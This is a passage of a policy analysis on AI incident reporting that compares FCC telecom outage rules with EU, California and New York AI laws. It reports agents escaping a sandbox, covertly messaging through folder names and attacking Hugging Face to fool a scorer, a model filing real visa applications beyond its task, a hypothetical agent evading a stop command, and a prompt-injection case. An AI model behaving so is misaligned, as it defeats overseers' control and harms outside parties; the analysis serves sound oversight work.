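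A breach of another company's systems at least resembles something the Commission's guidelines mention. An agent that left its sandbox without causing harm would be much further from the definition. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, by the consultant Hennis (2026), points out that the Act never mentions near misses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models mentions them in three places. For example, developers that have signed it must reassess their safety frameworks if serious incidents or near misses suggest that their models' risks are no longer acceptable. European regulators therefore expect these developers to learn from near misses, but the Act doesn't clearly require anyone to report them.

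### The visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a much less dramatic failure. It had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

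This is a near miss by almost any standard. The applications wasted little time and hurt nobody, but a model that mistakes a live government system for a practice one could also cancel someone's benefits or file a false tax return.

The same month, federal agencies published a definition that seems to fit it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, and two security agencies, NSA and CISA. It uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. It defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. The actions count even if they affect nobody outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that stops short of this but presents a foreseeable or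 imminent risk of it.

### Which trigger catches which case

The table compares three kinds of trigger. The last would require a report whenever a safeguard fails, whatever happens next.

| Trigger | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Depends on who counts as exposed | No |
| Kind of event | No in California, disputed in the EU | Probably not in either |
| Loss of a safeguard | Yes | Only if an instruction counts as a safeguard |

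Exposure is a poor measure for agents that can reach the internet. The score for the Hugging Face breach, like the score for the hypothetical theft of medical records, depends on what counts as exposure. If it includes every system the agents might have attacked, the score has no obvious limit. The visa applications are easier to count, since the model sent 20 forms to one website, but any sensible numerical threshold would be higher than that.

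The triggers in the current laws don't cover the visa applications because they require serious harm or, in California, deception that reveals a catastrophic risk. Hoefer's account mentions neither. Lawmakers could add "unauthorized access to another organization's systems" as a trigger, which would clearly cover the Hugging Face incident but might still miss the visa applications, because anyone can open a public web page and submit a form.

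A trigger based on the loss of a safeguard clearly catches the Hugging Face breach, because the agents left an environment that OpenAI had built to hold them. Whether it catches the visa applications depends on its wording, because the model seems to have ignored the limits of its task without breaking through any technical barrier. The definition used by NIST, NSA and CISA would include this case, since it covers "explicit or implicit policies" about the scope of a task, but a rule that covered only technical barriers would exclude it.

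### The argument for reporting near misses

The research organization GovAI proposed a broader reporting duty in September 2026. Its brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the more serious cases.

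According to the brief, the public learned about the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that rogue agents had broken into, and the AI developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Kara concludes that these laws have important gaps. Investigators drew specific lessons from the Hugging Face breach, but only because OpenAI agreed to an investigation, whose limited scope left important questions unanswered.

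Voluntary disclosure is a particularly weak source of information about near misses. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI identified the agents as its own, but if the agents had only left the sandbox, no outside company would have known. Developers may not know about their own near misses either. After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly found similar incidents that, according to Matias and Zhang, nobody had discovered or disclosed. That is good evidence that one company's report can prompt others to check their own systems, which is what the FCC hoped outage reports would do for telephone companies.

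Including training and internal use matters because a developer's most capable models are often not yet public. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow, especially if developers use AI to speed up their own research. Developers may also run internal models with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in the July test. A law that covered only released products would miss the period when a model is least understood and least restricted.

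Near misses also provide more data. Suppose one escape in 50 leads to serious harm. A regulator that hears only about serious harm would learn about one case and miss the other 49, which might have involved the same weakness. Hoefer adds that a large enough collection of reports could show which safeguards usually catch a failure and which alarming events rarely lead to harm. A regulator could then stop asking for reports on some of those events.

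### The argument against

The most practical objection to requiring near-miss reports is their volume. AI models try to get around their instructions fairly often. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Suppose a developer gives its agents a million tasks a week, and an agent tries to exceed its permissions in 1 of every 10,000. The developer would file 5,200 reports a year. If each took two hours, as the FCC estimates for an outage report, they would take about 10,400 hours, or the work of roughly five full-time employees. A large developer could afford that. But at a rate of 1 in 100, it would need about 500 people to write 520,000 reports a year, and the regulator would read few of them.

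The FCC had a milder version of this problem when reports of minor line failures piled up. California may also have little capacity for reading reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It also calls for the state to make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents, but too many trivial reports could make that information harder to find.

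Near misses also have vague boundaries. A telephone company can test whether a path is working, but almost any AI mistake could have caused harm in slightly different circumstances. The federal definitions rely on words such as "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable", and NIST, NSA and CISA leave a scale of severity for future work. The definitions also exclude actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads, so a company would have to find out who or what had instructed the agent before it could classify the event. This vagueness does little harm in voluntary guidance, but under a law with fines, cautious companies would report nearly everything and others could justify reporting almost nothing.

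The most serious objection is that a reporting duty could discourage companies from looking for faults. A developer that runs difficult tests and monitors its agents closely will find more near misses than a careless competitor, so it may look worse. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip a risk assessment, or do it less carefully, if the duty to report arises only from that assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it. Reports can also become evidence, and Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Legal protection for companies that report could reduce the fear of legal action, and GovAI recommends trying it.

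These objections are good reasons to write a narrow rule, but not to leave near misses out. Blocked attempts account for most of the volume, and a company could count them in a regular summary, much like the periodic reports on rates of harm discussed earlier. A minimum standard for monitoring would make it harder for companies to avoid reporting near misses by not looking for them. The FCC could rely on alarms that telephone companies had already installed on their 911 lines, but AI regulators can't assume that equally good alarms exist, so they would probably have to require some.

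### A containment failure as a simplex event

One way to keep the duty narrow is to model it on the simplex rule. AI developers often protect a test with several layers, such as a sandbox, restrictions on internet access and a monitor that can stop the agents. A regulator could require a report when one of these containment layers fails, even if the others hold. Like the loss of a path, such a failure is fairly definite, and a company can often confirm it without tracing any harm. The company has to investigate the failure anyway, so reporting it adds less work.

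However, containment layers are less independent than telephone paths. An AI agent may learn something from passing one layer that helps it pass the next, whereas a storm can't learn from breaking a cable. Suppose a developer uses three layers that each stop 99 percent of the attempts that reach them. If they fail independently, one attempt in a million gets past all three. But an agent that has passed the first layer may be unusually capable, or may have found a weakness that the layers share. If it then has an even chance of passing each of the other two, one attempt in 400 succeeds. The failure of a single layer is therefore a stronger warning for AI than for telephones.

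For the same reason, the FCC's four-day minimum wouldn't suit an escape. An agent can get past a layer and attack another company within hours, so a developer should have to report an escape the first time it happens. A minimum duration makes more sense for a layer that stops working. If a monitor is down for ten minutes while the sandbox holds, the developer could repair it without filing a report, but the developer should have to report a monitor that is down for several days while agents keep running.

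Developers also remove safeguards on purpose, as OpenAI did when it turned off its filters against cyber activity for the July test. Requiring a report each time would discourage useful tests. A regulator could let developers turn off a safeguard for a planned test without reporting it, but require an immediate report if any of the remaining layers failed. Tests that deliberately challenge the containment itself need an exemption, as long as the agents stay inside the area set aside for them. Otherwise a company would have to report every weakness it found through tests that regulators want it to run.

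Someone also has to decide what counts as a layer. A developer with ten layers would have more failures to report than a developer with one, although its models might be much safer. Telephone rules work similarly. A line with no backup path can't have a simplex event, but if it fails, it causes an outage that may be reportable. A regulator could set a minimum number of layers and ask AI developers to name their main ones in advance. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may be a starting point. Fischer and Presta report that its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, committed to four layers of controls and audits.

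A containment trigger would have made the Hugging Face breach reportable when the agents left the sandbox, before they attacked anyone, provided that OpenAI noticed. It probably would not have covered the visa applications. To cover those, a regulator could add a second trigger for any action a model takes on a live outside system without its developer's authorization. Anthropic would then have had to report the applications simply because they reached the State Department, without first deciding how serious they were or whether an instruction counts as a safeguard.

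## How quickly incidents must be reported

In the first two hours of an outage, a telephone company may not know what has failed, and the engineers who could find out are busy with repairs. A regulator that insists on speed will get reports with gaps and mistakes. The FCC accepts this, so it collects three filings about each outage and expects each to be more accurate than the last.

### The three filings

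In 2004 the FCC proposed two filings, a full initial report within two hours of the start of an outage and a final report within 30 days. Companies suggested sending a much shorter notice first, and the FCC agreed. The notice would alert the FCC and the Department of Homeland Security that a significant outage might be under way and give them someone to call, while hardly distracting the company from its repairs. Companies could then take three days to file the fuller report, which the FCC expected to be more complete and accurate by that time.

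| Filing | Deadline after discovery | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | 120 minutes | Company, date and time, brief description, services and area affected, name and telephone number of a contact |
| Initial report | 72 hours | Everything relevant the company knows so far |
| Final report | 30 days | Everything relevant, including the causes and any corrections to the initial report |

The online notification form has somewhat more fields than the law requires. According to the FCC's *Network Outage Reporting System User Manual* (2021), these include the threshold the outage crossed, the number of users potentially affected, and whether the failure occurred in another company's network. The initial and final reports share a template, so a company can keep whatever is still correct in the final report. The FCC expects some fields in the initial report to be blank.

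Companies must attest only to the final report. The person who files it must swear that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge and have the authority to legally bind the company to its truth and completeness. Companies must also be honest in the earlier filings, but they can give a best guess without swearing to it.

A company that withdraws a notification or an initial report must enter the reason in NORS. To change a final or withdrawn report, the company must ask the FCC to reopen it, giving a reason. NORS also shows companies their overdue reports and any final reports due within five days.

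### What starts the clock

A reporting deadline can run from when an event starts, when the company discovers it, or when the company concludes that it is reportable. Under the FCC's 2004 proposal, the deadline ran from the start of the outage, so a company that took 90 minutes to notice one would have had only 30 minutes left to file. Under the final rule, it runs from discovery.

The FCC's documents differ on when the 120-minute deadline starts. The 2004 order refers to the company's "first knowledge of the outage", while the NORS manual allows 120 minutes after the company determines that the outage is reportable. Suppose 15,000 users lose service at 9:00 a.m. and the company notices at 9:05. The outage reaches 900,000 user-minutes at 10:00, and staff finish counting the affected users at 10:30. The notification is due at 11:05 under the order's wording and at 12:30 under the manual's.

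A difference of 85 minutes doesn't matter much for telephones. Companies must also report both when the outage began and when they determined it was reportable, so FCC staff can see which companies are slow. But a similar ambiguity could delay an AI incident report by weeks, because it can take that long to establish what an AI system did.

Under US securities law, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, as Merken and Scarcella explain. A company could postpone this deadline by delaying its determination, so the rule also prohibits unreasonable delay in making it.

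### Faster and slower deadlines

A company must warn an affected 911 center, or the 988 crisis line, by telephone and in writing within 30 minutes of discovering the outage, unless the two have agreed on another method. Under current FCC rules, the first update is due within two hours of the warning, and further updates must follow until service is fully restored. Companies must also check their contact details for each facility every year. An outage counts only once it has lasted 30 minutes, so a center may wait an hour for a warning even if the company noticed the failure immediately.

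Internet telephone (VoIP) companies have more time to notify the FCC. They have 240 minutes if the outage could affect 911 or 988, and 24 hours if it meets only the general threshold. They don't file an initial report. The FCC may learn about a large VoIP outage 22 hours later than about the same loss of ordinary telephone service, although the customers are equally cut off.

Outages on undersea cables have a different timetable because a ship may have to sail to the break. Companies had eight hours to send the notification during the rule's first three years, and now have four. An interim report is due within 24 hours of the company receiving the repair plan, and a final report is due seven days after the repair. Companies don't have to report maintenance they have announced to customers unless it overruns. Similarly, AI developers that switch off a safeguard for a planned test could be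 required to report it only if the safeguard stays off after the test was supposed to end.

### Daily reports during disasters

A hurricane can cause hundreds of outages at once, and three filings for each would be a poor way to track them. The FCC created the Disaster Information Reporting System (DIRS) in 2007, after a panel reviewing Hurricane Katrina found that poor coordination had slowed repairs. When the FCC activates DIRS for an area, companies report daily which equipment is down, whether it has power and how many users lack service. Emergency managers use this information to decide where to send help. The FCC also publishes totals, such as the number of failed cell sites in each county, without naming the companies.

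DIRS was voluntary at first. In 2012 some companies suggested it as a model for VoIP outage reports, but the FCC rejected the idea. It argued that companies cooperate during a disaster because the need is urgent and everyone already knows about the damage. In an ordinary outage, the FCC might never learn the cause unless the company had to report it. In earlier trials of voluntary outage reporting, participation had been patchy and the information very poor.

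By 2024 the FCC had also decided to stop relying on voluntary reports during disasters. It required cable, wireline, wireless and VoIP companies to file daily DIRS reports, starting on February 20, 2025. A trade association for small and medium-sized operators objected that its members lacked the staff to write reports during a disaster. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC replied that small companies often serve rural and underserved communities, so exempting them would hide the condition of those networks.

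The mandatory system soon proved cumbersome. Companies had up to ten worksheets to complete, with overlapping questions, and had to file every day even if nothing had changed. The FCC's *Resilient Networks; Disruptions to Communications* (2025) proposed to simplify it, and the agency adopted most of the changes on May 20, 2026:

- One form replaces the ten worksheets for companies that enter their data by hand, and shows only the questions relevant to their services.
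- These companies can report "no change" with one click.
- Companies no longer file a final DIRS report within 24 hours of the end of an activation.
- Companies that don't own or operate facilities in the disaster area no longer report to DIRS.

The last two changes took effect in June 2026, while the new form requires software changes. The order also added a requirement that operators of special networks for police, firefighters and other emergency workers report on those networks, starting no earlier than November 30, 2026.

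Almost all the savings come from the fourth change. The FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2026) estimates that this change will save companies $3.9 million a year, compared with $143,000 for the simpler forms and the end of the final report. Resellers had often guessed about equipment they didn't own or repeated what its owner had already reported. They still have to file ordinary outage reports in NORS, because they know which of their own subscribers lost service and the network's owner often doesn't. AI regulators could similarly have the company that runs a model report whether its safeguards were working, and have businesses that build products on the model report what happened to their customers.

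Two organizations wanted to keep the DIRS final report, partly as a record for later analysis. The FCC answered that companies' estimates of when service would return were often wrong and sent repair crews and supplies to the wrong places. That is a good reason to drop the estimates, but the FCC still loses some information about causes, since companies that report to DIRS on time don't have to file in NORS. It may know that a hurricane caused an outage, but not why one company's generators failed while another's kept running. The agency acknowledged this problem when it refused to suspend NORS during DIRS-Lite, its informal system for smaller disasters.

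### Deadlines for AI incidents

The main AI rules give companies between 24 hours and 15 days. None of the deadlines runs from the event itself.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or widespread infringement | 2 days | Awareness of the incident |
| | Death | 10 days | Awareness of the incident |
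| | Other serious incidents | 15 days | Awareness of the incident |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
| | Death | 10 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
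| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery of the risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that it occurred |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery of the risk |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

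Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets two deadlines. A provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the period given in the table. A provider that is still investigating on day 15 must therefore file anyway, but it may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later, much as a telephone company does. However, because a serious incident must result from the AI system, a provider could argue that it wasn't aware of one until it suspected that its system had played a part.

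For general-purpose models, the Act sets no number of days but requires developers to report "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it, explicitly counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Of the four sets of AI rules, the code is the closest to the FCC's three filings.

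New York's 72-hour deadline was one of the most contentious points in negotiations over the law, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists both the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines in the amended version. California's 24-hour notice goes to the appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency, not only to the office that collects ordinary incident reports.

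New York and California require only short reports. New York's must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's law lists the same four items. A developer in California therefore has 15 days to write about as much as a telephone company has two hours to write. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to.

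New York may be able to require more. The amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk notes that a new office in the department can also approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports. This could spare companies from reporting the same incident on several timetables.

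### One incident on three clocks

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to order medicines. On day 0, the model's developer learns that the agent kept placing orders after staff told it to stop, and that wrong doses injured two patients. The hospital has switched the agent off, so there is no imminent danger. Nobody knows yet whether the agent or a pharmacist chose the doses. On day 20, engineers find that the agent had evaded the stop command and changed the doses.

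The table shows what a regulator would have received by each day if the developer filed every report at its deadline. It assumes the facts known on day 0 were enough to start all three reporting periods.

| Day | FCC's three filings | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notification with a brief description and a contact | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 | Initial report: two injuries, agent switched off, cause unknown | Short report | Nothing |
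| 15 | Nothing new | Nothing new | Short report |
| 30 | Sworn final report, with the cause found on day 20 | An update, if the developer sends one | An update, if the developer sends one |

The comparison depends on assuming that the developer discovered the incident on day 0. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the developer didn't confirm that until day 20. If it persuaded California that it had discovered the incident only on day 20, its report would be due on day 35, and the state would know nothing on any of the four days. New York's reasonable belief standard makes this argument harder, because two wrong doses and an agent that ignored an order to stop are probably enough for a reasonable belief. The report under the EU code would probably be due on day 15, because the developer knew on day 0 that its model was involved.

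### Early notice and late discovery

A first notice that doesn't have to explain the cause suits AI incidents at least as well as telephone outages. A developer may need weeks to work out why an agent misbehaved, so a regulator that waits for an explanation will lose more time than it would with an outage. The two-hour deadline is less important for AI, because a regulator could often do little in the first two hours, whereas the FCC needs to know quickly whether an outage could be part of an attack. A notice within one to three days, followed by a sworn report after about 30 days, would probably be enough for most AI incidents.

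This arrangement works only if developers are allowed to be wrong in their first notice. If they had to swear to it, their lawyers would probably want to wait for the investigation. A regulator should let developers withdraw a mistaken notice, but should keep the notice and the reason for its withdrawal on file, because some events that turn out not to be reportable will be near misses that are useful to study.

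A rule like the 30-minute warning to 911 centers may be even more useful when an AI agent attacks another company. The AI deadlines in the table are all for reports to authorities, but the victim can often do more than a regulator to limit the damage. A developer that finds its agent inside another company's network should have to warn that company at once. It could give the warning before knowing how the agent got in, just as a telephone company warns a 911 center before knowing why calls are failing.

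None of the four sets of AI rules has an equivalent of DIRS. If an AI-powered worm were spreading, an update every four weeks would be of little use. A regulator could prepare a short daily form for cloud companies, model hosts and developers, covering which systems were affected and which defenses were working. Requiring a report on causes afterwards would also be sensible, since DIRS no longer provides even a final status report.

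Starting the reporting deadline at discovery is the part of the telecom system least suited to AI. It works for telephones because alarms usually reveal a large outage within minutes. An AI developer may discover an incident only when it searches old logs, and in October Anthropic disclosed visa applications that its model had begun filing in May. A developer that finds an escape five months after it happened and reports it within 72 hours meets New York's deadline, even though the warning comes five months after the escape.

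Regulators could reduce delays more effectively by limiting how long developers can leave logs unchecked. If a developer reviews its logs every 90 days and then has 15 days to report an incident, the regulator may wait 105 days. Shortening the reporting deadline to three days would reduce that wait to 93 days. Keeping the 15-day deadline but requiring weekly reviews would reduce it to 22 days, provided that the reviewers recognize the incident. Starting the deadline when the incident occurs, rather than when the developer discovers it, would not solve the problem, because a developer that found an old incident would already have missed the deadline and might prefer not to report it.

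Regulators could also copy the two time fields in NORS and require AI developers to give the date of the event, the date of the first warning sign and the date they decided to report. A long gap between the first two dates would suggest poor monitoring, and one between the last two would suggest reluctance to report. Credible complaints from users or researchers should count as warning signs, so that a developer can't push back the second date by leaving them unread.

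Diffuse harms, such as bias in a hiring tool, are better suited to the regular reports discussed earlier, which are due on fixed dates. If one of those reports shows that a rate of harm has passed an agreed limit, the deadline for a separate incident report could be counted from the day the developer calculated that rate.

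## What a report must say about causes

A telephone company's final report has to explain why the outage happened. On the NORS form, the company gives a written account and also picks answers from fixed lists. A computer can count those answers, so FCC staff don't have to read every report to learn how often, for example, dead batteries cause outages.

### How the outage form records causes

The written account can be up to 5,000 characters long. According to the FCC's 2013 NORS manual, it must contain enough detail for a reader to reach the same conclusions about the causes as the writer. The company also describes the causes in its own words rather than the form's menu terms, which lets FCC staff check whether the menu choices fit the facts.

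The company chooses a direct cause, a root cause and up to two contributing factors from the menus. The direct cause is the event that set off the outage. The root cause is the underlying problem, and under the manual's definition, correcting it should prevent the same or a similar outage. If an excavator cuts a cable and calls fail because the line has no second route, the cut is the direct cause. The root cause may be a lack of diversity, the telecom term for backup routes and equipment.

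The menus draw on 19 broad categories, such as power failure, software design and planned maintenance. Most have subcategories, some very specific. For example, the subcategories for a cable hit by an excavator include careless digging and digging without warning. Others cover mistakes by the cable's owner, such as failing to find the cable, marking it in the wrong place or burying it too close to the surface. Customers lose service in every case, but each cause needs a different remedy.

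The manual also directs companies' attention to causes they can change. A company should choose storms, animals or other outside forces as the root cause only if it can't trace the outage to itself or a supplier. If an earthquake breaks equipment that was poorly braced, the root cause is the hardware design. If an alarm warns of a power failure and staff don't respond properly, the root cause is procedural.

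Sometimes engineers can't find the cause, for example because service returned while they were still testing. The form has entries for this, but a probable cause that the company can't prove goes under "unknown", so a count of the menu choices leaves out the company's best guess.

The form also has fields for best practices, which are numbered in an industry list. The company enters the practices that might have prevented the outage and those that reduced its effects, and says whether the list needs a new practice or a change to an old one. Other fields cover the maker and software version of the failed equipment and the steps the company is taking to prevent a repeat.

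### The dispute over a single root cause

Before 2004, a final report had to identify the root cause of the outage. The FCC proposed asking for all the causes instead, because experience with the old rule had convinced it that an outage could have more than one root cause. Some commenters replied that each outage has only one root cause but may have many contributing factors. The FCC agreed and required reports to identify both the single root cause and the contributing factors.

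The dispute was partly about words, since companies would list several causes either way. A single root cause makes the statistics simpler, because each outage falls into one category and the shares add up to 100 percent. But the company has to choose, and two engineers may reasonably choose differently. After a cable cut, one might blame the digging and the other the lack of a backup route. Suppose 100 cable cuts cause outages in a year, and a backup route would have prevented 60 of them. If companies name the lack of a backup as the root cause in only 20 of those 60, the root-cause statistics will understate the number of preventable outages by two-thirds.

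The FCC added a checkbox where the company must say whether the outage happened at least partly because the network didn't follow engineering standards for diversity. The company must check it if diversity appears as the root cause, as a contributing factor or in the best practice fields. Networks were becoming more dependent on one another, and the agency wanted to know how many outages better backups would prevent. The checkbox let staff count these outages without searching the text of old reports, which the agency said would take a great deal of time.

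### The AT&T outage of February 2024

The form has to compress a lot of information, as AT&T's wireless outage of February 22, 2024 shows. At 2:42 a.m., during routine maintenance, an AT&T employee added a piece of equipment to the network with the wrong configuration. Three minutes later the network went into a protective mode and disconnected every device. The outage lasted at least 12 hours and affected more than 125 million devices. It blocked more than 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 attempts to reach 911. The FCC investigated and published its findings that July.

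The wrong configuration explains how the outage began, but not why one mistake could take down AT&T's network across the country. AT&T's procedures called for a colleague to review the work, but nobody did. The company hadn't tested the equipment adequately in the laboratory or after installing it. Its controls didn't ensure that someone approved changes to the core network, and it had no good way to limit the damage once the outage started. Engineers needed nearly two hours to reverse the change. Then so many phones tried to rejoin the network at once that they overwhelmed the systems that register them, which delayed full recovery for hours.

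On the 2013 form, AT&T could have chosen the root cause "Insufficient Supervision/Control or Employee Error", which the manual recommends when there are several procedural causes. That entry would cover the skipped review, the poor testing and the missing approval. The two contributing factors might be software that accepted a dangerous change without a warning, and the overload during recovery. These choices would classify the outage sensibly for statistics, but an engineer at another company would learn much more from the FCC's full account.

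### Tracing the causes of a model's behavior

Some AI failures have causes much like those of AT&T's outage. A developer may give an agent permissions it doesn't need, leave out a monitor or release a faulty update. Engineers can find such a fault in the records, correct it and test the repair.

Several faults of this kind contributed to the Hugging Face breach, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's agents worked in separate sandboxes but installed software from a shared store, which didn't keep its users apart. Agents noticed one another's activity there and began leaving messages in folder names. Monitoring was also inadequate. OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

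Other causes lie in the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as the tools an agent can use; and cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. Contextual factors are often the easiest to trace. In one example, security testers sent an email containing hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Copilot gave the testers sensitive information. Investigators can find the email, but it is much harder to find out why the model followed the instructions, because training adjusts an enormous number of settings using vast amounts of text. Even after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI knew exactly which version had failed but could name the new training signal only as one likely cause.

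Engineers often confirm the cause of a network fault by reproducing it, but a model's behavior may not recur. Models generate text partly at random, so an agent can act differently each time it gets the same task. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 of every 200 runs. If engineers repeat the task 100 times, they have a 61 percent chance of seeing no violation. They would need about 600 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. An incident can also arise from interactions among components that each work as expected, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out.

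The FCC's definition of a root cause is hard to apply to a model's learned tendency. A developer might retrain the model and never see the behavior again in tests, but it could still return in a different setting.

Events shortly before the Hugging Face breach show the danger of correcting only what engineers can trace. On July 4, agents overloaded the shared software store with requests and took it down. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, fixed a flaw that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the store with a fresh copy on July 6. It restarted its tests on July 7, and within a day agents were exchanging messages through the new copy. Fixing the flaw had not stopped them from communicating or looking for ways to cheat. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar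 incidents as agents become more capable.

A form that allows only one root cause could hide this problem. A developer would have good reason to choose a permission error every time, because it can prove and correct one. Learned tendencies would then rarely appear in the statistics, much as missing backups could go unrecorded when outages are attributed to cable cuts. A checkbox would help here too, letting the developer report whether the model's own behavior contributed to the incident, whatever root cause it had chosen.

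### What outside investigators could establish at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end of six days on site, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. To check how complete the transcripts were, they chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

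With this material they could reconstruct what happened and much of the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. In the test, each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs. The agents soon found how to work out the data without breaking in, but they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

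The agents wrongly believed that the scorer read transcripts. OpenAI hadn't set it up that way, so an agent could have passed by submitting the data it had worked out. Network traffic records would show the attack but not this mistaken belief, which the investigators found in the agents' reasoning and messages.

An agent's reasoning may also affect whether an incident is reportable. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents tried to manipulate their transcripts but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. An agent that fakes a record to fool an automated scorer fits California's deception category less clearly than one that fakes it to fool the staff.

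The investigators could say much less about why the agents had these tendencies. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why so many followed requests from the board. The investigators couldn't pursue this explanation, and they couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

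The investigators could also study only a short period. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after the investigation's period ended on July 13. When OpenAI replaced the software store on July 6, it erased the earlier messages there. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.

Even the evidence the investigators had was hard to read. Some transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the team used AI agents to analyze them, with about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They missed a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and sometimes described malicious acts too charitably. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying,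 but they couldn't rule it out.

### The fields in proposed AI report forms

Several organizations have proposed standard forms for AI incidents. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published a list of key components for mandatory reports in 2025, and the OECD and the European Commission have written their own. Sidhu and colleagues compared the three.

| Form | What it asks about the system | What it asks about causes |
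|---|---|---|
| European Commission | EU database number, serial or batch number, software version | What went wrong and the likely cause; the root cause can wait for the final report |
| OECD | How people used it, how autonomous it was, whether several systems interacted | Whether AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor; categories such as human error, misuse and overreliance |
| CSET | Technical documents on the system, its models and their data | Detailed categories from the start |

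The Commission's approach to causes suits a first report. The OECD's categories would be more useful in a final report, because a regulator could use them to compare causes across incidents. Sidhu and colleagues propose a form with some of the advantages of both. It separates what the system did from why it did it, and has filers mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Using the same labels for causes would avoid the weakness in NORS, where a probable cause counts as unknown.

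A report on an incident involving an AI agent needs more than a product number and a software version. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts about incidents in which someone attacks an agent, and much of their list of what to report would also suit incidents that an agent causes. The list includes the tools the agent could use and those it did use, the identity and permissions it acted under, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and its messages to other agents. They also distinguish the autonomy an agent had by design from the autonomy it had in practice. A person may have had to approve every action, or may have told the agent to carry on alone.

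Their list also includes the chain of delegation, meaning who asked whom to do what. In the Hugging Face breach, naming the agent that broke in would explain little. One agent found working passwords and posted them for the others, and another coordinated much of the earlier research into cheating. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received assignments directly or indirectly from that coordinator.

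A company can fill in these fields only if it has kept the logs. EU law requires companies to keep logs for high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that it doesn't specifically require records of tool calls, memory or delegation. They also warn that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually. If Anthropic had kept logs for only six months and taken a little longer to find its model's visa applications, the earliest records might have been gone.

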